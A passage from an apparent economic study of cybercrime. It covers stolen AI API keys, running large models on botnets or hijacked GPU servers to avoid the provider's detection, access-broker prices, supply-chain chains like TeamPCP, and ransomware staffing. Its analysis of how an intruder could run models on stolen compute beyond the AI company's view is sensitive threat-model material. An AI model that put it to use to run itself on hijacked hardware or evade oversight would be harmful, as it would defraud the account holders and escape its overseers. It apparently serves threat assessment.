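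Mining was nevertheless the usual way to exploit a stolen cloud account at that time. ADMIN Magazine's *Cryptominers Target Cloud Infrastructure* (2023) cites a Google report from September 2022 in which 65% of compromised cloud accounts had been used for mining, and says that a single attack could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars within days. At 53 to 1, a thief who ran up a $300,000 bill would have earned less than $6,000. Mining probably appealed to thieves because they could start it automatically on any machine they reached and didn't need customers to get paid.

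### Stolen keys to AI services

A thief can earn much more from the same bill by selling something that buyers would otherwise have to pay for. AI companies charge for their models by use, and they identify whom to bill by a key, a string of characters that the customer's software sends. Someone who copies the key can use the model at the customer's expense. The thief doesn't need any hardware, because the model runs on the AI company's machines.

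Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139 describes such a business. Microsoft sued in December 2024 and two months later named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said members of the group had collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources, used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own, and resold the access. They also gave buyers instructions for making images the services were supposed to refuse, including sexual images of celebrities.

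Anyone can buy ordinary access to an AI model legally, so a reseller of stolen access normally has to charge less than the official price. A reseller who can get round the model's restrictions sells something the official service doesn't, and may be able to charge more. If a thief runs up a $10,000 bill on a stolen key and resells the access at half price, the thief takes in $5,000. Mining that ran up the same bill would bring in about $190 at Sysdig's ratio.

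In 2024 the security company Permiso deliberately exposed one of its own Amazon cloud keys to see what thieves would do with it. A service offering sexual conversations with chatbots soon found the key and made about 75,000 requests in two days, which cost about $3,500. Other researchers had estimated that, in the worst case, a thief who used everything the account allowed could cost a key's owner more than $46,000 a day. Permiso's bill came to about $1,750 a day, less than 4% of that estimate. One experiment can't establish what is typical, but it suggests that a reseller can run short of paying customers well before it reaches the key's limits.

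Customers eventually discover the theft from their bills. A customer whose monthly charges jump from $200 to $5,000 will usually look for the reason, and many set up automatic alerts or spending limits. A large company with a large and variable AI budget may take longer to notice. Once the theft is discovered, the AI company can cancel the key in moments, leaving the thief with nothing to sell. The reseller therefore has to find new keys about as fast as the old ones stop working, much as Storm needed new machines to replace those on blacklists.

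An AI company can also see the requests it receives, so it may detect misuse even if the customer never checks the bill. A thief who wants to avoid this detection has to run a model on hijacked hardware.

### Which hijacked machines can run a large AI model?

The first requirement for running an AI model is enough fast memory to hold its parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up about 500 gigabytes. Most of the computation runs best on graphics processors (GPUs).

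| Machine | Typical memory available | Largest compressed model that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Home router | well under 1 GB | nothing of much use |
| TV box | 1–4 GB | up to a few billion parameters |
| Gaming PC | 8–32 GB on the graphics card | roughly 10–50 billion parameters |
| Server with eight 80 GB GPUs | 640 GB | about a trillion parameters |

The devices that make up the biggest botnets are among the least useful by this measure. Just 500 of Kimwolf's two million TV boxes could hold a trillion-parameter model if each spared one gigabyte of memory, but they would have to pass their intermediate results to one another over home internet connections.

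Models write text in small pieces called tokens, each roughly a short word, and every token depends on the ones before it. If each token's calculation passed through 500 boxes in a line, with a delay of 50 milliseconds at each step, one token would take 25 seconds and a 500-token answer would take about three and a half hours. Running some of the boxes side by side would shorten the wait, and the network could work on many answers at once, so its total output might still be worth something. But the network would be poorly suited to running an AI agent that has to read the result of each action before choosing the next.

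In 2022 a project called Petals showed that volunteers could run a model with 176 billion parameters over the internet on consumer graphics cards, at about one token per second. A botnet of gaming PCs could presumably do something similar. Training a large model is harder than running one because the machines have to exchange far more data, and home connections are thousands of times slower than the links between GPUs in a single server.

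Hijacked devices also disappear without warning when people switch them off or defenders clean them up. If each of 500 machines has a 99% chance of staying available for the next hour, the chance that all 500 do is less than 1%. Keeping a second copy of each part on another machine would raise the chance of getting through the hour to about 95%, so an operator with plenty of machines can deal with this, but the delay between machines is harder to fix. The 99% figure may be generous, since Storm's sending machines stayed connected to the researchers' go-betweens for an average of only 40 minutes, although some may have carried on working elsewhere.

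A botnet can run many separate small models much more easily than one large one, because each gaming PC could handle its own task without waiting for the others. Botnets therefore become more useful as small models improve, particularly for work that doesn't require the best model available, such as writing scam messages.

### Three days with an eight-GPU server

Large models run best on the machines that companies watch most closely. A server with eight high-end GPUs is expensive, and its owner usually has work for it. A thief who takes over an existing server competes with the owner's jobs, which slow down or fail. A thief with a stolen cloud account can start a new server, but cloud companies usually limit how many GPUs an account can use, and the charges begin immediately.

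Suppose a thief nevertheless holds such a server for three days, or 576 GPU-hours. The table uses round, illustrative figures of $3 an hour to rent a GPU and $1 a day in mining earnings per GPU. Actual prices vary a good deal.

| Use of the server | Calculation | Value over three days |
|---|---|---|
| Rental value | 576 hours × $3 | $1,728 |
| Resale at half price | $1,728 ÷ 2 | $864 |
| Mining | 8 GPUs × 3 days × $1 | $24 |

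Mining brings in about 1.4% of the server's rental value, close to the 1.9% implied by Sysdig's estimate. Mining income would have to rise 72-fold to match the rental value. Even if rents halved and mining income rose fivefold, the rental value would still be about seven times the mining income. GPU mining lost its most important market in 2022, when Ethereum stopped using it.

Reselling the time earns more but is harder. The thief needs a customer who will accept a server that could disappear at any moment and put data on a machine that belongs to someone else, so selling at half price may be optimistic. An intruder who wants to run AI models needs no customer and can use up to the full $1,728 worth of computing, so the same theft is worth about 70 times as much to that intruder as to a cryptojacker.

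All of these values depend on how long the theft lasts. Copying a 600-gigabyte model to the server would take about 80 minutes at one gigabit per second. That is a small part of a three-day theft, but if the owner notices after three hours, the thief has used $72 worth of machine time and spent almost half of it copying the model. If each theft lasted three days, keeping one server running for a month would take ten thefts, each with a new victim and another transfer of the model.

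## What is access worth, and does it lead to more access?

A hijacked server may share a network with machines that hold payroll records or customers' data. An intruder who can reach those machines can use the access, keep it for later, or sell it. Initial access brokers specialise in breaking into organisations' networks and selling the access to other criminals, often ransomware groups.

### From an infected laptop to a company network

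A broker can start with passwords that somebody else stole. An infostealer is malicious software that copies saved logins and other data from a computer and sends them to whoever controls the software. Criminals call the bundle from one machine a log. *Tracking What Works* (2026), which analyses 53,896 logs from the summer of 2025, describes logs containing details of the machine, the browsing history and a list of files.

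Chapman (2026) warns in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware* that an infostealer on an employee's home computer can lead to a breach at work if the employee has ever used a work password on it.

Single logins cost very little. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) examined Genesis Market, a site that sold access to infected devices, and found that the asking price depended mainly on how many online services the victim had logins for:

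**price = $6.26 + $0.05 × number of services**

A device with logins for 100 services would cost $11.26, and each additional login would add only five cents. Access to a company's network costs much more, and a ransom is larger still.

| What the criminal gets | Typical amount | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Access to one infected device | $1–$20 asked | 2023 |
| A login to a cloud service | $10.23 on average | 2024 |
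| Access to an organisation's network | $671 on average, asked | 2025 |
| Ransom revenue per claimed victim | just over $100,000 | 2025 |

The cloud figure comes from IBM research that Nadeau (2024) describes, and the network figure comes from Chapman. Some of the increase between the rows probably reflects the work of sorting through many logs to find a working login to a company worth extorting, since most home computers don't hold one.

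### What sets the price of a network?

Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) covers 530 sale threads on five criminal forums in the second half of 2025. Sellers typically advertised the victim's country, its revenue and the privileges of the account for sale, meaning what the account can do on the network. About 31% of listings were for organisations in the United States. Of the privileges advertised, 43% were those of an ordinary account on the victim's network and 32% were those of an account that could administer the whole network.

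Rapid7 thinks administrator accounts are worth more because a buyer can attack almost immediately, though it doesn't publish prices by privilege. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* reports that brokers also cite the victim's revenue to justify their prices. But revenue doesn't explain price changes well. On the forum Exploit, the average victim's claimed revenue fell from $314 million to $58 million in a year while the average price rose sixfold. On BreachForums, revenue rose slightly while the price halved.

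The overall average in Rapid7's data rose from $2,726 to $113,275. Rapid7 attributes much of the increase to DarkForums, an English-language forum it had not included the year before. On RAMP, an invitation-only Russian forum with almost as many listings, the average was about $6,400.

The higher figure is also hard to reconcile with what brokers earn. If all 530 threads had a price, an average of $113,275 would put the total at $60 million for six months. Chainalysis traced only about $14 million in payments to brokers in all of 2025. Either most of the expensive listings never sold or the sellers accepted far less.

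Court records give a few actual sale prices. In 2023 a Jordanian broker, Feras Albashiti, sold access to 50 companies for $5,000, or $100 each, according to The Record's *Jordanian initial access broker pleads guilty to helping target 50 companies*. The buyer was an undercover FBI agent, who later paid him $15,000 for a program that disables security software. The program cost three times as much as access to all 50 companies, although Albashiti may have given a bulk discount on the access.

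### Less than two cents of each ransom dollar

Chainalysis traced $14 million to brokers, which is 1.7% of the $820 million it traced to ransomware groups in 2025. This comparison is rough, because ransomware groups get into many networks without a broker. In caveats that BeInCrypto quotes, Chainalysis adds that brokers also sell to one another and to criminals who don't use ransomware.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) provides data to adjust for the first problem. It summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Attackers got in through an earlier compromise, often by another group, in 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, up from 15% in 2024. If such cases brought in 30% of all ransomware revenue, or $246 million, brokers received about 6% of that $246 million.

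Even 6% may be too low, because some suppliers never advertise. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that one group passed access to another in 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds, because the first group now often installs the second group's software as it breaks in. Partners who work this closely don't need to advertise on a forum, and tracing firms may not recognise the payments between them.

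Some brokers also take a share of the ransom. Aleksei Volkov, a Russian broker, charged up to $1,000 for access plus a percentage, according to ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks*. Two of his victims paid about $1.5 million in total, of which he received roughly $256,000, or 17%. That averages $32,000 for each of his eight confirmed victims, far more than the flat fee. But he had to wait for victims to pay and trust the ransomware group to tell him how much they had paid.

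Even at 17%, most of the money goes to the people who carry out the extortion. Every ransomware attack requires access, but a buyer who can choose among many sellers doesn't have to pay what it is worth to him. At $100,000 per claimed victim, a ransomware group that pays $671 for each network recovers what it spends on access if about one purchase in 150 leads to an average attack.

Most purchases of access probably lead to nothing. At $671 each, $14 million would cover about 21,000 purchases. Ransomware groups claimed about 8,000 victims in 2025, and if 30% of those attacks began with an earlier compromise, that is 2,400. By this rough estimate, about one purchase in nine ended with a victim named on a leak site.

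### Too many ways in

The security firm Darkweb IQ found that the average price of access fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. The Record quotes the firm as blaming an "oversupply of cheap but operationally constrained inventory", meaning that much of what brokers offer is hard to use. Stolen cloud logins also got cheaper, but only by 13% between 2022 and 2024, according to IBM. DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* cites an estimate that infostealers stole 1.8 billion logins in the first half of 2025, nine times as many as in the previous six months.

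Infosecurity Magazine reports that brokers' total income stayed at about $14 million from 2024 to 2025 while the price of access fell, which suggests that they were selling more. This fits the oversupply explanation better than weaker demand. Weaker demand could also have lowered the price, since access is worth less when fewer companies pay ransoms, but brokers' total income should then have fallen too.

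About three-quarters of the price fall had happened by 2025, when the average was $671. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) attributes the whole fall to AI agents that automate break-ins, but it dates their release by criminals to the first half of 2026. The glut therefore began before those tools appeared, though AI may well be adding to it now.

An intruder who gets much better at breaking in would therefore be selling access in a crowded market. Even one who replaced every broker Chainalysis has identified would take in about $14 million a year, less than ransomware groups collect in a week.

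### When one victim opens the way to others

Access, unlike money in a bank account, can produce more of itself. Suppose each break-in gives the intruder a way into *m* other organisations on average. One break-in then leads to *m*ⁿ new ones in the *n*th round. If *m* is 2, the tenth round adds 1,024 break-ins. If *m* is 0.5, the chain adds about one victim in total before it ends.

For most victims *m* is probably well below 1, because breaking into a network like a dentist's doesn't give intruders access to other networks. It is much higher for companies whose customers trust their software or let them hold keys. Kutscher describes intruders who break into online software suppliers, steal the keys stored there and use them to copy data from the suppliers' customers.

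An intruder who breaches a supplier may get into only a few of the customers exposed by the breach. In 2023 an intruder got into the customer-support system of Okta, which handles logins for thousands of companies. The intruder obtained files belonging to 134 customers but used them to take over active sessions at only five.

### The TeamPCP campaign

The best recent example of access leading to more access is TeamPCP, a group that attacked open-source software that programmers build into their own products. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who describes a cycle in which the hackers broke into a network where programmers were developing a popular tool and hid malicious code in the tool. That code reached other programmers, whose logins then let the group tamper with more tools.

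*Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) describes one of these chains. In late February 2026, TeamPCP stole a digital key belonging to Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its keys but missed some. On 19 March, TeamPCP published a tampered version of Trivy, which ran inside thousands of companies' automated systems for building software. Victims further down the chain included the European Commission and GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. In May, a self-spreading program did similar damage through popular software libraries.

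| Result of the campaign | Amount |
|---|---|
| Organisations potentially compromised | more than 1,000 |
| Logins and keys exposed | more than 500,000 |
| Data copied | at least 300 gigabytes |
| GitHub's internal code repositories copied | about 3,800 |
| TeamPCP's asking price for GitHub's code | $50,000 |
| Cost to victims | hundreds of millions of dollars |

The number of organisations reached depends on what counts as reaching one. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gives a higher figure for just one of the tampered tools, LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models. But that figure counts organisations whose logins may have leaked, and TeamPCP may never have used most of those logins.

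Nobody has published what the group earned. Information Age reports that police accuse the two arrested men of receiving an undetermined amount of cryptocurrency. One charge is dealing in criminal proceeds of $100,000 or more, but that figure is the threshold for the offence, so the actual sum could be much larger.

According to MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues hacking groups, TeamPCP tried to make money from its access through cryptocurrency mining and theft, the sale of stolen code, and partnerships with extortion groups. The price for GitHub's code works out to about $13 per repository. Flare's *Supply Chain Ransomware* (2026) mentions data sales at $95,000, which may refer to the same code.

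In ramimac.me's *TeamPCP Interview Transcript*, an interviewer asked the group why it hadn't demanded a ransom from GitHub. The group replied that it wanted money quickly and that working with others helped it sell information fast. Nobody has verified this account, and a group that had failed to get a ransom might give the same answer. But the explanation makes sense for a small group with 500,000 logins, because each extortion takes time and the logins may stop working in the meantime.

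The partnership with a ransomware group called Vect was supposed to solve that problem. Vect gave its software to every member of BreachForums, so there were many potential attackers. Yet in April, Check Point Research (2026) found only two victims listed on Vect's leak site, both from TeamPCP's attacks. Others may have paid before Vect listed them. Vect's software also had a fault that permanently destroyed some files, which gave victims less reason to pay for a decryption key.

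TeamPCP was extremely good at using access to gain more access, but there is much less public evidence that it could make money from a thousand victims at a similar rate.

### How access expires

Stolen money keeps its value until someone freezes it, but access can stop working at any time if an employee changes a password, a company fixes a flaw or a defender notices the intruder. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days. That figure includes ransomware groups, which reveal themselves when they demand payment. The median for espionage was 122 days, and a hidden program called BRICKSTORM lasted nearly 400 days in some networks.

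The decay limits how much access an intruder can accumulate. Suppose an intruder gains *a* new ways in each week and a fraction *d* of the existing ones stop working. The stock stops growing when losses equal gains:

**stock = a ÷ d**

If an intruder finds 100 new ways into systems each week and loses 10% of the stock weekly, the stock levels off at 1,000, however long the intruder keeps going. If defenders double the rate of loss, it levels off at 500. An intruder with a larger stock has to keep working just to replace what expires.

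Some access lasts much longer. In 2024, criminals got into the accounts of as many as 165 customers of the cloud data company Snowflake with logins that infostealers had collected. Some of the passwords had not been changed since 2020. A ransomware group called The Gentlemen apparently built up a large stock of access before it began operating. Check Point Research reports that the group had about 14,700 hijacked devices and 969 working logins to companies' remote-access systems. The group named 38 victims within weeks of starting, so the stock was useful, but that number equals about 0.2% of the devices and logins it held.

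Much of the rest may never be worth anything to anyone else. A buyer can't fully check a login without using it, and after using it he has little reason to pay. A seller can sell the same login twice, or sell one that the company is about to cancel. Using access also shortens the time it lasts, because an attack on one customer of a supplier warns all the others. A way into a small charity with good backups has few uses, even if it lasts for years.

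### Selling the same skill legally

People who can find security flaws can earn money without breaking into anything, because many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws in their products. In October 2025 Apple raised its top award to $2 million, with bonuses that could take it above $5 million. But few people earn close to that. Apple had by then paid about $35 million to 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000. Google paid nearly $12 million to 660 people in 2024, an average of about $18,000.

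HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, said in 2025 that it had paid out $81 million in a year. That is almost six times what Chainalysis traced to initial access brokers. Bounty hunters can also bank the money directly, without mules or launderers.

Exploit brokers offer more money. These companies buy zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker, and sell them mainly to governments. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for an exploit that breaks into an iPhone. In 2025 a start-up in the United Arab Emirates offered up to $20 million for a way to take over any smartphone with a text message.

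The few known sales were for much less than the advertised maximums. Peter Williams, a former executive at a US defence contractor that makes hacking tools for governments, pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing at least eight of the company's exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker. He received about $1.3 million, while prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million.

Buyers on ordinary criminal forums pay even less. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) found that most exploit prices there were below $2,000 and none exceeded $8,000. The products differ, since many forum exploits use flaws that the software maker has already fixed, while governments want flaws that nobody else knows about. Criminals sometimes pay more for exploits of unknown flaws, as CL0P reportedly did before its Accellion campaign.

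Secret flaws can keep their value far longer than stolen passwords. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that were secret when the exploits were written. On average, a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after someone wrote an exploit for it. A quarter stayed secret for less than a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. Writing a working exploit took a median of 22 days.

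RAND also estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using different data in the same year, estimated that a second party discovers 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. Both studies predate AI tools that search for flaws. Those tools should shorten the time a flaw stays secret if many people use them on the same software.

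AI systems can already do bug bounty work. In 2025, one called XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking. But bounty programmes pay people or companies that can prove their identity, and the company behind XBOW collected the money. The legal market can be oversupplied too. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports.

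A bounty hunter may earn nothing for weeks of work if someone else reports the flaw first. Still, a 70% chance of a $100,000 award is worth $70,000 on average, and a broker selling networks at $439 each would need about 160 sales to match it. Volkov's known share of the ransoms was larger, at $256,000, but CyberScoop's *Russian access broker sentenced to over 6 years in prison* reports that he received 81 months and must repay his victims at least $9.1 million, about 35 times that share. Police arrested Volkov in Rome, so brokers who stay in Russia run less risk of such punishment.

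## Which jobs in cybercrime need people?

A ransomware group that buys access to a network still has to find the valuable files, copy or encrypt them, bargain with the victim and collect the money. Insiders and rivals have leaked the internal records of several groups, so a good deal is known about who does this work and what they earn.

The best-studied leak is from Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups of its time. In February 2022 it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a Ukrainian researcher responded by publishing its internal chats. *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (Cornell, Roughan and colleagues, 2026) reports 168,740 messages among 450 accounts over twenty months, although some people may have used more than one account.

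### Conti's payroll

Conti was organised much like an ordinary software company. Krebs on Security (2022) describes a human resources department and separate budgets for programmers, testers, server administrators, reverse engineers (who take software apart to find weaknesses) and hackers who attacked victims' networks. A manager called Mango counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July. Most earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month.

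*Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) quotes a budget that Mango sent to Conti's leader. The last column divides each team's budget by its headcount.

| Team | People | Monthly pay | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Collecting public information | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
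| New team (one person yet to start) | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

These people cost about $1.8 million a year. Chainalysis traced at least $180 million in ransoms to Conti in 2021, but much of that went to affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with a ransomware group's tools for a share of the ransom. Conti most often kept 20%. If it kept 20% of the $180 million, it made $36 million, and Mango's payroll was about 5% of that.

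Mango's budget covered only part of Conti. In the chats, Gray and colleagues found 419 addresses that Conti used to pay salaries. These received $21.9 million, or about $1.1 million a month, which is more than seven times Mango's budget. Some of the difference came from managers, who were paid much more than ordinary staff. Addresses claimed by one manager, known as tramp, received $1.2 million.

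Much of the work at Conti was repetitive. Microsoft updated the antivirus program built into Windows about every four hours, so testers had to keep checking that it still didn't detect Conti's software. An experienced employee told a new tester that the work was "generally not difficult, but monotonous". Other staff kept asking for money to renew servers and domain names. In September 2020, one of them reported that Conti had forgotten to pay for a domain and had probably lost control of hijacked computers as a result.

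Conti also needed people on duty around the clock, because a victim might want to negotiate at any hour. Staff complained of working for days without sleep, and many left. To replace them, Conti advertised on ordinary Russian job sites, and recruiters told some applicants they would be testing the security of big clients. Employees didn't know their employer's name and wondered why they were paid in cryptocurrency. This deception may help explain the low wages, since someone who thinks a job is legal won't ask for extra pay for the risk of arrest.

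The managers were harder to replace. Cornell and colleagues found heavy turnover among people who sent few messages, while the most active accounts remained visible. On 21 February 2022, shortly before the leak, Conti told its staff that the boss had gone into hiding and that it couldn't pay everyone. According to The Intercept (2022), Conti asked them to take two to three months off. Dozens of trained workers were of little use without the person who had the money, although Conti was reportedly operating again within weeks.

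A ransomware group can be small. A leak from The Gentlemen exposed only nine accounts, according to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026). One administrator ran the servers, built the encryption software and managed the payouts. Yet The Gentlemen tied for the largest share of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026. The leak may not have included everyone, and small groups leave more of the work to affiliates and outside suppliers.

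### Why so much of the work is maintenance

Tedious work like Conti's seems to be common in cybercrime. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, draws on eleven interviews with people who ran "booters", websites that sell DDoS attacks, and on searches of an archive of 25 criminal forums and chat channels containing more than 70 million posts. Its three case studies cover botnets and booters, a program called Zeus that stole bank logins, and the forums themselves.

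Booter services, Zeus malware and cybercrime forums all needed somebody to keep a service running for customers who couldn't run it themselves. Booter operators rented servers, moved when a hosting company banned them, and dealt with complaints. Zeus originally sold for several thousand dollars a copy. After its source code leaked, hardly anyone would pay for the program, but people could still charge a monthly fee to set it up and maintain it. Forum moderators read posts and removed spam, sometimes for nothing and often for around $20 a month.

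Customers notice the maintenance of a booter's servers mainly when it stops, and they leave for competitors if the service keeps going offline. Collier and colleagues report a shortage of competent people willing to manage the servers. Smaller services therefore resell the capacity of larger ones. One operator said that 70% of his attack power came from other sites.

Workers also quit because they get bored. One person wrote, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it," referring to a program that hijacks household devices. The interviews cover only booters, a low-paid part of cybercrime, but Conti's chats show the same tedium and turnover in a much richer business.

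Collier and colleagues explain that booter operators hadn't automated this dull work because many lacked the skill to do so, and because hosting and payment companies kept shutting their accounts. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) argues that organisation and logistics matter more than programming in these businesses, and predicts that AI tools made for ordinary offices will help with that work.

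### What affiliates do for 80%

Initial access brokers receive less than two cents of each dollar that ransomware groups collect, while affiliates commonly keep 80 cents. Affiliates have to use access to a network to give the victim a reason to pay, and they often negotiate the payment too.

The group behind Conti kept between 5% and 40% of each of the 17 Conti ransoms that were visibly split on the blockchain. Its most common cut was 20% for Conti, compared with 35% for Ryuk, its earlier ransomware. The samples are small, but they are consistent with groups having to offer affiliates better terms over time.

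In May 2025, someone broke into the website that LockBit ran for its affiliates and published the database, which covered about four months. Anyone could join for $777. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) found that LockBit had labelled 62 of the 75 accounts "newbie" and one "scammer".

In *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, Gray, Manatova and colleagues identified 118 victims of these affiliates, of whom 81 negotiated and 18 paid a total of $2.46 million. Only ten of the 75 account holders received a ransom. A single payment of about $2.1 million made up most of the total, and the other 17 averaged about $20,000 each.

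These results are probably worse than usual, because police had badly damaged LockBit's reputation the year before. They still show that someone can buy professional ransomware for $777 and earn nothing from it.

Negotiation seems easier to standardise. Castaño and colleagues analysed the attackers' messages in 51 of the chats and found recurring stages, which suggests that affiliates followed a common script. Some also researched what the victim could afford. Cisco Talos' *xoxo to Prague* reports that when one victim said it couldn't pay $100,000, the attacker replied, "Seven directors at 14k can't chime in?"

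### How do criminals trust each other?

A ransomware affiliate can't sue if he doesn't receive his 80% of the ransom. LockBit therefore let victims pay the affiliate directly. The affiliate then sent 20% to LockBit, whose administrator released the decryption tool only after receiving it, so the affiliate and the administrator needed each other to complete the deal.

Under this arrangement, affiliates couldn't decrypt even a sample file themselves, and victims sometimes waited until the next day for the "boss" to come online. It also works poorly for data extortion, because an affiliate who already has the stolen files can demand payment for a promise not to publish them without the group's help.

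Cybercriminals want to be anonymous so that police can't find them, but an anonymous partner can take the money and disappear. The sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus studied this problem in *Industry of Anonymity* (2018), for which he interviewed more than 200 people, including former cybercriminals, police and security professionals. One solution is to keep the same nickname for years, so that other people can learn how its owner behaves without knowing the owner's legal identity.

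Forums make a bad reputation more damaging, because members can post complaints and administrators hear disputes and ban cheats. In January 2024, two leading Russian-language forums banned LockBit's representative after an access broker complained that the group hadn't paid him.

A criminal group's concern for its reputation protects its partners only while future business is worth more to the group than cheating them. In March 2024 the ransomware group AlphV received $22 million after an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States. The affiliate who had carried out the attack complained that AlphV had kept everything, and the group shut down. If AlphV had taken only a 20% commission, it would have earned $4.4 million. The other $17.6 million equaled its commission on another $88 million of ransoms. AlphV also had less future business to lose, because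 the FBI had seized its websites three months earlier.

The affiliate said he still had the stolen data, and another ransomware group soon used it to demand a second payment. Cheating an affiliate can therefore hurt the victim too.

Escrow offers some protection, but both sides must trust whoever holds the money, often a forum administrator. In 2015 the administrators of Evolution, a criminal marketplace, disappeared with customers' escrow money, which observers estimated at about $12 million.

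Lusthaus also found that many cybercriminals rely on people they know offline. In parts of Romania, for instance, online fraudsters worked with friends and neighbours, who couldn't cheat them and then escape by choosing a new nickname.

Black Basta, which reportedly extorted more than $100 million, had both office employees and affiliates who worked independently online. Its leader, Tramp, apparently the same man as the Conti manager, supervised the employees in at least two offices, probably in or near Moscow. Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* adds that the affiliates were often his former associates from Conti and other operations. *Behind Black Basta* (Yoshikawa, Kasuya and colleagues, 2025) examined about 200,000 leaked messages and found that members ate and slept at the office and limited their contact with outsiders.

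Even this didn't keep the group together. Members quarrelled over money, and some left for rivals. Security Affairs reports that some operators took victims' ransoms without supplying working decryption tools. In February 2025 somebody leaked the chats. People who work side by side can't run off with the money as easily, but they also know more about each other that they could reveal.

### Sending someone to the office

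Black Basta's office staff could attack foreign companies without leaving Russia, but the Silent Ransom group sometimes needs a person in the victim's building. The FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026) warns that the group's members usually pose as IT support by phone or email, but also send people to victims' offices to access their computers.

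Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, reports from thousands of leaked messages that the group found these people by advertising ordinary work, such as courier jobs, on the messaging app Telegram. It is unclear how many recruits understood what they were really doing. The messages also mention payments to forgers and a shopping list that included a $3,200 printer for identity cards.

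The apparent leader estimated that only one recruit in ten was usable. Some disappeared with money they had received, and others backed out at the office entrance. If a group spends an amount *a* on each recruit and a share *s* of them do the job, then

**cost per usable recruit = a ÷ s**

If each recruit cost $1,000, a figure invented for illustration, and one in ten succeeded, each success would cost $10,000. This leaves out the chance that a recruit goes to the police. The group discussed tracking its agents in case they stole from it or talked to the FBI, and one agent appears to have been caught in Chicago.

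Even $10,000 would be a small expense if the group's own accounts are right. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) gives a total of $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, or about $7.7 million each. The total would equal a quarter of what Chainalysis traced to all ransomware groups in 2025. Chainalysis linked some addresses in the leak to known extortions but didn't confirm the total. It is also unclear how much of the money depended on the agents, since the group could often get the data by phone.

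### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea has many skilled programmers, but US companies can't legally employ them. To get remote jobs, the programmers need an American identity and a US address where the employer can send a laptop. Americans known as laptop hosts keep these laptops switched on at home so that the programmers can connect from abroad and appear to be in the US.

One host, Christina Chapman of Arizona, helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 US companies. According to the US Justice Department, the workers used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million between 2020 and 2023. Investigators found more than 90 laptops at her home. In 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850. If that sum reflects her fees, she received about 1% of the money.

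Three other Americans lent their real identities to overseas programmers and kept the employers' laptops at home. Two of them also took drug tests on the programmers' behalf. The programmers earned about $1.28 million, of which the three received at least $59,000, or about 5%. The programmers couldn't do without this help, but as with access brokers, an essential service doesn't bring a high price when others can supply it.

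People willing to host laptops for North Korea's remote workers seem fairly easy to find. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. A UN panel estimated in 2024 that these workers earned $250 million to $600 million a year, so needing identities and addresses had not kept the business small.

### Four kinds of job

These cases suggest sorting jobs by what the worker has to supply. Some jobs require more than one thing. A laptop host, for example, may supply both an identity and a place to keep the computer.

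| What the job needs | Examples | Can criminals buy it? | Known costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only labour | Testing software, running servers, answering customers | Yes, easily | About $20 a month for some moderators; $1,000–$2,000 for most Conti staff |
| A legal identity | Opening an account, getting a job | Yes, by renting or stealing one | About 5% of wages for three Americans; 10% for the money mule in the earlier example |
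| Physical presence | Keeping a laptop, entering an office | Yes, but recruits can be unreliable | About 1% of takings for Chapman; ten recruits per usable Silent Ransom agent |
| Another person's trust | Selling on credit, attracting affiliates, handling large sums | Only partly, through escrow and deposits | A commission or a large deposit, and often years of dealing |

Labour is the easiest to replace, and for many tasks it doesn't matter who does the work or where. Pay still varies a lot with skill. Mango mentioned programmers who earned $5,000 to $10,000 a month, several times the usual wage. Language also limits who can do a job. Conti recruited Russian speakers, and Silent Ransom needed people who could sound convincing to American lawyers.

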